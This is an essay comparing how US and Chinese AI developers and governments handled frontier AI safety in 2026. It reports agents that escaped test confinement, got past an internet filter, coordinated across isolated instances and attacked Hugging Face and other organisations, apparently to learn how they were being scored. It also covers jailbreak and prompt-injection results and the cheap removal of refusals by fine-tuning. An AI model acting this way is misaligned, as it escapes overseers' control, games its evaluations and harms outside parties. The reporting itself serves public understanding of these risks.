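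Concordia AI's monitoring platform compares developers across borders. It tracks models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for risks from hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). According to the platform's 2026 updates, listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May but safety against loss of control was not. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

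### Refusing dangerous requests

The best-known comparison of how models handle dangerous requests comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST released in September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models, when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training). Anthropic cites these figures correctly. They measure how easily the safeguards fail under attack, and don't show how R1-0528 responds when someone simply asks for help with a crime.

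CAISI also tested whether agents would obey hostile instructions planted in the material they were working on. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey them. In a simulated environment, they sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

CAISI did not test the Chinese and American models under quite the same conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran models from downloaded weights rather than through the developers' own services, but that can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish. CAISI probably tested DeepSeek's models without any filters DeepSeek adds on its own website, and the closed American models with whatever filters their developers add. This is a fair test of what a criminal could get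 from a downloaded model, but a less fair test of how carefully DeepSeek runs its service. The American models also included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI does publish, so openness alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. His interest in that conclusion is a reason to look for other evidence. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, examined the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that it refused every harmful request the testers made directly. *Security Stress Test* also found that, under attack, the model's safeguards failed at least 98% of the time in every area tested, and the model remained almost as useful as before. DeepSeek has evidently trained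 its model to refuse harmful requests, but the training doesn't stop a determined attacker.

An April 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic reports that the model failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did. LLL's *Kimi K2.5*, an automatically drafted summary of the study, adds that Kimi was more inclined to flatter users and cooperate with misuse, although its capabilities were close to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic describes the assessment as independent, but the summary lists the Anthropic Fellows Program among the researchers' institutions, alongside Brown University, Imperial College London and others, so the assessment was independent of Moonshot but not entirely of Anthropic.

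SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, later evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found the same pattern. The model was only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind on safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

On the leaderboard *RefusalBench*, both countries have models that refuse often and models that rarely refuse. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refuses 95% of the time and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refuses 91% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 and Amazon's Nova Pro refuse almost nothing. High rates are not always good, because a model that refuses too much also turns away doctors and security researchers. The scores suggest that refusal depends on each developer's choices, and that Moonshot may have changed its approach after K2.5. The leaderboard doesn't measure how well models keep refusing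 under attack, which is where the Chinese models in the other studies did worst.

### What changes when anyone can download a model

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an attacker's account and fix a weakness for all users at once. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. LLL reports that in the Kimi K2.5 study, one tester with under $500 of compute and about ten hours of work cut the model's refusal rate from 100% to 5% while preserving its main capabilities.

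At that price, a refusal rate is a poor measure of what a skilled criminal or a foreign intelligence service could do with an open model. It matters more for casual users, who won't take the trouble. Attackers already use open models. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

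Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking its developer. Researchers could test Kimi K2.5 without Moonshot's approval and repeat the tests later on exactly the same model. With a closed model, they depend on the access the developer grants, and the developer can change the model at any time. Chinese companies publish less about their precautions, but outsiders can study many of their models more freely than the best American ones. This makes failures easier to find, but it doesn't fix the copies already in circulation.

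*Red Lines* (2026), a report that treats Chinese AI as a threat to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss also has open weights, so it is just as impossible to recall, and it has been very popular. NIST reports that in the month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss began with at least twice as many downloads as R1.

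Later releases don't fit well with Anthropic's observation in May 2026 that Chinese developers were starting to close their best models. In July, Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3, its strongest model at the time, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open-weight models?* infers from the release of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 that Beijing did not consider the risk of publishing them unacceptable. Unlike the developers Anthropic describes, Baidu used to keep its models closed and has started to publish some of its flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

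If Chinese developers close their best models, they will be able to monitor and correct them, and fewer criminals will have free access. But outsiders will know less about Chinese models unless the companies publish much more than they do now.

### Who has held back a model?

American developers delayed or stopped more of their own work in 2026 than in any earlier year. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped running outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause of training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training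 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted after an agent in training got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

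These costly decisions show that competition doesn't always prevent a company from stopping. But they were mostly reactions to accidents, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. On 3 September, between its two pauses, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model until then. Before the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the option of slowing down the whole industry, though neither promised to go first. As the Future of Life Institute points out, their condition was that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms that everyone can verify.

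In August, Axios contrasted the American delays with Chinese developers that were "forging ahead" and training their open models to be better at hacking. Its main example was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, which claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that included the Linux kernel. Z.ai said the release would help defenders find flaws before attackers do. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), the company also said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test. That claim is doubtful, because Epoch AI later estimated that the model was months behind the best closed models on such tasks. But if Z.ai believed the claim when it published the weights, it was accepting a great deal of risk on other people's behalf.

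The contrast was less clear by autumn. Concordia AI reported in September that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for offensive hacking. Staged release is real restraint because it gives defenders time to repair their software. But if the company eventually publishes the weights, staged release only delays attackers' access to them.

External constraints, rather than the companies' own caution, led to several of the year's other stoppages. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its newly released Fable 5, citing national security. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance took agent features offline a few weeks later because they did not yet know how to comply with new Chinese rules on humanlike AI. Zhipu also postponed releases, which Reuters attributed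 to a shortage of chips.

### Agents that reached outside systems

The worst American accidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing or training their models. In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models, while the company was evaluating how well they could hack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

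At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

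These incidents matter because the two companies with the highest scores in the table both tried to confine their agents and failed. None was a catastrophe, and people eventually stopped the agents, but the incidents are small examples of what researchers mean by loss of control.

The Future of Life Institute records only one comparable case at a Chinese company, in which an Alibaba system took actions without permission. The graders thought Alibaba dealt with it properly. One explanation for the difference is that Chinese models are not yet as good at breaking into computer systems. NIST reports a CAISI test in which models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. An agent that gets stuck halfway through an intrusion is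 much less likely to break out of a test environment by accident. American companies also have more compute, so they can run more agents at once, and 1,200 agents have more chances to find a gap than a handful do.

Chinese companies may also have had accidents that nobody has reported. Even Anthropic, which got the highest grade for sharing information, disclosed its first incidents about three months after the earliest one. Victims sometimes come forward first, as when Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. If a Chinese agent damaged a foreign company, the incident might become public the same way, but it might not if the agent damaged a Chinese company or did no visible harm.

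The short list of Chinese incidents is not good evidence that Chinese companies confine their agents better, because weaker models and less disclosure could also explain it. If weaker models are the main reason, incidents should become more common soon, since GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, averaged only 11 steps on the same network that Kimi K3 attacked weeks later.

### Resources, capability or culture?

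Testing uses money and chips, and Chinese developers have less of both. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a shortage of advanced chips limits safety evaluation as well as training and serving customers. Testing a model for another month can use chips that would otherwise serve paying customers, which is a bigger sacrifice for a company that can't buy more. This is probably part of why Chinese companies test less, and it means export controls could make Chinese models less safe as well as less capable.

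A lack of resources can't explain the missing documents, because a few people can write a safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy in a few months, and Alibaba can afford that. Wealth doesn't guarantee care in the United States either. Meta has one of the largest AI budgets in the world and got a D+ overall, and xAI got an F.

Chinese developers are good at making models refuse when the state requires it, so lack of skill is not a convincing explanation either. NIST's CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Political censorship is easier than stopping a determined attacker, and the same model may do one well and the other badly. Still, the pattern suggests that Chinese companies restrain their models most where the authorities are paying attention. The index's graders also criticized leaving the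 dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity".

This habit may come more from the system Chinese companies work under than from indifference. If a regulator decides what a company must do, publicly promising to do more earns the company little credit and exposes it to blame if it breaks the promise. American companies had no federal law to follow for most of this period, so voluntary frameworks were their main way to reassure customers, employees and politicians. Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of researchers in Chinese laboratories worry about safety. According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek has worked to stop its agents from cheating to get high scores.

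Capability seems to matter at least as much as culture. Anthropic first restricted a model because of its hacking skills in April 2026, after building Mythos Preview. Z.ai's staged release and Moonshot's curbs on hacking came five or six months later, after their own models had become good at the same work. That delay is close to the Chinese lag in capability, as one would expect if developers in both countries add precautions when a danger becomes hard to ignore. Two examples can't establish a rule, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot has yet kept a finished model from the public as Anthropic did. A stronger test will come when a Chinese developer builds a model that clearly matches Mythos Preview and has to decide whether to publish the weights.

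## What do the two governments require of their AI companies?

A Chinese developer needs the state's approval before offering a model to the Chinese public, while an American developer needs no such approval from the federal government. China's rules on releasing a model are therefore stricter, although President Trump says that China has no guardrails. But most Chinese rules concern what AI tells the public, and few address catastrophic risk. California's law does address catastrophic risk, but a company that follows it can still release any model it likes.

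| Measure | Legal force | Main duties | Does it target catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI measures (August 2023) | Binding | Security assessment and registration before public launch | Hardly |
| China: labelling rules (September 2025) | Binding | Marking AI-generated content | No |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Guidance | None that a regulator can enforce | Yes |
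| China: rules on human-like AI (July 2026) | Binding | Protecting users of AI companions | No |
| California: SB 53 (January 2026) | Binding | Publishing precautions and reporting incidents | Yes |
| New York: RAISE Act (January 2027) | Binding once in force | Similar to California's | Yes |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Partly |
| EU: AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (August 2025) | Binding | Testing, reducing risks and reporting incidents | Yes |

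### Registration in China

China has no single AI law. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes layers of regulation that began with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and synthetic media in 2023. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services followed in August 2023, and the paper calls them the first binding rules on generative AI in any country. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and carry out a security assessment. Almost any public chatbot could influence opinion, so the leading developers all have to do both.

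A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including political content, discrimination and commercial misconduct. The company tests its model on samples of questions, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, treats it as a requirement for providers. A company that ignored the standard would be unlikely to be registered.

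None of the five groups covers weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes that China classifies AI systems mainly by their capacity to shape political discourse. This helps explain why Kimi K2 Thinking was much more censored in Chinese than in English. A developer that trains its model to pass the Chinese assessment has little reason to spend the same effort on other languages or on requests about biology.

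After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to mark AI-generated material with visible labels and with information hidden in the file. Rules in force since July 2026 cover AI companions and other services that imitate a person. The December 2025 draft of these rules would have required providers to remind users every two hours that they were talking to a machine, and to have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. These safety rules protect users from the product but do not address disasters that would harm the wider public.

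The largest gap is before launch. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model and let its staff use it for months without registering it. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests had been Chinese, the registration rules wouldn't have applied to them. The rules also don't clearly cover a company that only publishes weights for foreigners to download.

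### What China has on catastrophic risk

China's fullest official treatment of extreme AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. Version 2.0 warns that people could lose control of AI and that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework is guidance, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law. It may be most useful as a draft of future rules, because Chinese regulators often publish guidance and standards before they write binding rules.

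An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?* says it requires ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments for AI. *Boiling the Frog* quotes weaker wording from Article 20, which directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation". That wording requires the government to act but doesn't specify what developers must do.

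Ethics review is closer to a duty on developers, and it can apply before anything is released. According to *Boiling the Frog*, organisations that work on AI must set up internal ethics committees and consider ethics throughout a project. Such a committee could in principle stop a dangerous training run, but it would be judging its own employer's project, much as OpenAI's safety advisers do.

China also has a binding rule on reporting incidents, though it wasn't written for AI. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, generally within four hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. A company would presumably have to report an AI agent that damaged its systems, but probably not one that deceived its developers during a test without damaging anything.

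China may add to its requirements. *Boiling the Frog* reports that China's standards body is writing a mandatory national standard on agent security, although for low-risk uses such as office work regulators now rely mostly on companies' self-assessments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei contributed to the report, as did foreign academics and SaferAI. It shows that these ideas are respectable in China, though it represents no government's position. The report also finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined have stable arrangements for reporting incidents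 and near misses.

### Has Beijing used its power for safety?

The Communist Party can stop a company without waiting for a specific law. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app in a dispute over data security. An American regulator that acted so quickly against a company of that size would end up in court.

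With AI, the state has used this power openly against content and unregistered services. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products. Its targets included face-swapping tools and missing labels. Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew their agent features in 2026 because of the rules on human-like AI, which suggests that large companies take new regulations seriously. These cases concern fraud, privacy and public order. Beijing did not publicly object when Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Officials could have privately told a developer to hold back a model, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

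The power therefore helps safety, but how much depends on what officials know and want. A government that can shut down a laboratory overnight would be well placed to deal with an AI system that was getting out of control, if somebody told it in time. Employees may hesitate to report the problem if they expect to be punished for the accident.

### Federal power in the United States

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and didn't issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). *Bounding the Black Box* notes that Congress had passed no binding AI law by early 2026. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examines American models under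 voluntary agreements with their developers. It can point out a danger, but it can't demand access to a model or forbid a release.

The federal government can still stop a company by other means. Trump argues that it already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. The Commerce Department's June order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 supports his claim. The public record doesn't show Beijing intervening in this way against a specific frontier model.

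However, companies can't easily predict how a government will use improvised powers, and those powers don't always serve safety. Earlier in 2026, the administration declared Anthropic a security risk and barred it from government work after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later ruled the ban illegal, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. In a Fox News interview in September, Trump cited an action against Anthropic "three months ago" as proof that America has guardrails. Yeni Şafak takes him to mean the ban, but the date better fits the suspension of Fable 5.

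The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is the administration's main answer to the accidents of the summer. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. On 3 December they met officials and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

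Those controls address the right problem, since they cover models that a company is still testing, but their enforcement is weak. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and it can miss a deadline it promised to meet without breaking the law. Whether the auditors publish anything critical of the companies will be the first useful evidence of how well the controls work.

The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force, named after the president's preferred term for AI and led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October the force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The request creates no legal duty, but companies that depend on the government for contracts and permits have reason to comply.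 Trump has also announced a rule that might bind companies. He says the Securities and Exchange Commission will soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

### State laws, and Europe's

California's governor vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on a new model's risks before releasing it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

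The law defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must come from certain causes, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it injures or kills someone, but a model's deception can count without any injury if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report an escape like the one in July.

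SB 53 requires developers to explain their precautions but sets no minimum standard for them. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $500 million or more a day that Google plans to invest in 2026. The law's protection for employees who report dangers may matter more than the fine, because the state has few other ways to learn what happens inside an AI company.

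New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. An Illinois law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers, and it took effect on the same day as California's. Laws like this one don't address catastrophic risk, so the number of state AI laws is a poor measure of how strictly America regulates frontier models.

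The administration wants to eliminate many of these laws. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* describes a December 2025 executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calls for a single federal law to replace them. A national standard would spare companies from following dozens of different rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and if the courts struck down California's before Congress acted, the most direct American duties on catastrophic risk would disappear.

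The European Union's written rules go further than either country's. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to fall in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn from the European market. These rules apply to both American and Chinese companies. But Epoch estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with less than half the operations of the European threshold and about a twenty-fourth of California's. A compute threshold can therefore miss efficient Chinese models, although the Commission can also apply these requirements to a model on other grounds.

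### Would regulation hand China the lead?

American opponents of regulation most often argue that China would overtake a regulated American industry. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned one weekend in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). Trump said the same weekend that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

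By November Trump sounded milder. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told CBS on 8 November, "I don't mind guardrails," adding that he didn't want to put the United States in "a deep second position". The change was smaller than it looked, since he had also said "we can put guardrails" in September, the day before his attack on the supposed conspiracy. But his party had just lost both the House and the Senate, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), and he said he was willing to work with Democrats on AI safety. He didn't say which guardrails he would accept.

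How much a rule would shrink the American lead depends on what it delays. Suppose a law held every new American model for two months of outside testing, and the best Chinese model was seven months behind. The gap between models on the market would shrink to five months. It would not shrink by another two months with each new model, because developers would keep training during the tests. The gap might also shrink by less than two months, since Chinese developers that distil American models would get access to them later too. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident takes far less time than such testing.

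A halt to training is different because the United States would lose most of its lead if its developers stopped for six months and Chinese developers did not. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to MeriTalk. Johnson's warning is a serious objection to such a bill if it passed without a Chinese counterpart, but a poor objection to SB 53. Politicians who call both "regulation" are using the argument against a pause to oppose much less burdensome rules.

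David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He also suggested that they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. He is right that nothing forbids a company from being careful, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show. But under the race models, a company might still want a rule because it would also slow its American rivals.

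### How Beijing uses the American threat

Chinese officials also cite their rival when they discuss AI risk. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay listing six dangers of AI. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of Beijing's clearest accounts of how it sees AI risk. Chen put political security first and warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and stir up division. He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he didn't claim anyone had used them against China.

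Chen runs the secret police, so he has an interest in a threat that justifies more surveillance and control. But American safety researchers share his worry about automated hacking, and it gives Beijing its own reason to care about how capable models behave. He called for a faster start on a system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported the essay under a subheading on how technology was outpacing existing laws. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen describes innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement", a formula that leaves little room for slowing down.

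China's response that weekend was a less direct refusal to slow down than the headline of Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, implies. Chen's essay didn't mention the American proposals. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when a reporter asked him about Amodei's essay, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. In that essay, Amodei asked for both slower development and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials were unlikely to welcome a slowdown paired with chip controls, so the episode doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer without them. In November, Xi told Trump that AI must always remain under human control,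 according to Global Times (2026).

### Does China have no guardrails?

Taken literally, Trump's claim is false. A Chinese company must assess and register a public chatbot before launching it, label its output, and correct the chatbot when it breaks the rules. No federal law requires an American company to do the same. Trump has partly conceded this. In the September interview he said that "President Xi is the guardrail". In November his interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump answered that whatever Xi says there is law.

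A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. China's registration rules don't require a developer to test whether its model could help build a biological weapon or escape the developer's control, while California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks. An American company that complies with SB 53 therefore tells the public more about catastrophic risk than the registration rules require a Chinese company to tell anyone. But Trump can't easily use that comparison, because it relies on the kind of state law his administration is trying to overturn.

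The claim also fails as an argument against American rules. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones even though they must register their models at home before launch. Registration may have slowed them somewhat, and a duty to test for dangerous capabilities could burden developers more than a duty to filter political content. Still, the Chinese experience is evidence that a country can regulate the release of AI models and stay close to the frontier.

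## Would a longer American lead make AI safer?

A longer lead would let American developers slow down without losing first place to China. It would also delay the spread of each new dangerous capability, giving governments and companies more time to prepare. But nothing obliges American developers to use the lead for safety, and the main policy for lengthening it, restricting China's access to chips, may make China more hostile.

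The argument for a longer lead has four premises: that close competition discourages caution, that a developer with a lead can slow down without falling behind, that American developers would do so, and that the US government can lengthen the lead. If American developers wouldn't slow down, the government could lengthen the lead and gain little safety from it.

### Anthropic's case

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic described the scenario it hopes for in 2028, with American models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. It calls this lead "breathing room" in which democracies can set the rules for AI. The paper warns that if Chinese developers stay close, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments may be reluctant to regulate them.

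The paper recommends that Washington tighten chip controls, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad. It doesn't call for a limit on how fast American companies develop AI. Amodei later called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

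Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down by themselves only by the amount of the American lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if the democracies slowed any further. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his conclusion that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible".

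The best evidence for the value of a lead comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic says that with access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Six months later, the best open-weight model was still months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If a Chinese developer had matched Anthropic and published its weights, attackers could have had an equally good tool before anyone had fixed those bugs. A lead gives defenders time to fix bugs even if the leader never slows down.

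A lead could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. If a developer finds that a new model deceives its testers, it has more time to retrain the model when no rival is about to release something comparable. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei compared the AI he expects to a country of 10 million people, each as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in every field. A mistake with such a system could be impossible to undo, so extra months of work beforehand could be very valuable.

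Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Restrictions on chips and distillation would weaken Chinese competitors that sell cheaper models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. But some of Anthropic's choices cost it money. It refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China, according to Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for the company. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims about Chinese competitors against other sources, but it doesn't make them false.

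### Does a close Chinese rival discourage caution?

A close rival may well make developers less careful, but most of the documented pressure on American developers comes from other American companies. If Chinese models fell from seven months behind to 24 months behind, pressure from China would shrink, but the stronger pressure from American competitors would remain.

Expert testimony also suggests that China cares more about wide adoption than about having the best model. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough, and Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. If they are right, China is less likely to respond to an American slowdown by racing to build the most advanced models, and the United States may already have more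 room for caution than its politicians think.

A longer lead in capability would do little to reduce commercial pressure from China. A free model that is good enough for most customers can take business from OpenAI or Anthropic even if it is two years behind on the hardest tasks.

### How much time does a lead buy?

Suppose the American lead is L months, meaning that China needs L months at full speed to reach the current American level. If American developers halve their speed and Chinese developers don't change theirs, the gap shrinks by half a month every month. The lead therefore lasts 2L months. In that time, American developers make the progress they would otherwise have made in L months, so they gain L extra months.

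A leader that uses up a lead of L months by slowing down gains L months of extra time, however much it slows. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last 4L months, and during a complete pause it would last L.

The leader can slow down for longer before losing its lead if the follower learns from its models. Suppose half of China's progress depends on copying American advances, and this half slows in proportion when American progress slows. If American developers halve their speed, Chinese developers fall to three-quarters of theirs. The gap then shrinks by a quarter of a month every month, so the lead lasts twice as long as it would if Chinese developers kept their full speed.

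| American lead | Lead lasts, if China keeps full speed | Extra time | Lead lasts, if half of China's progress is copied | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 48 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 48 months | 24 months | 96 months | 48 months |

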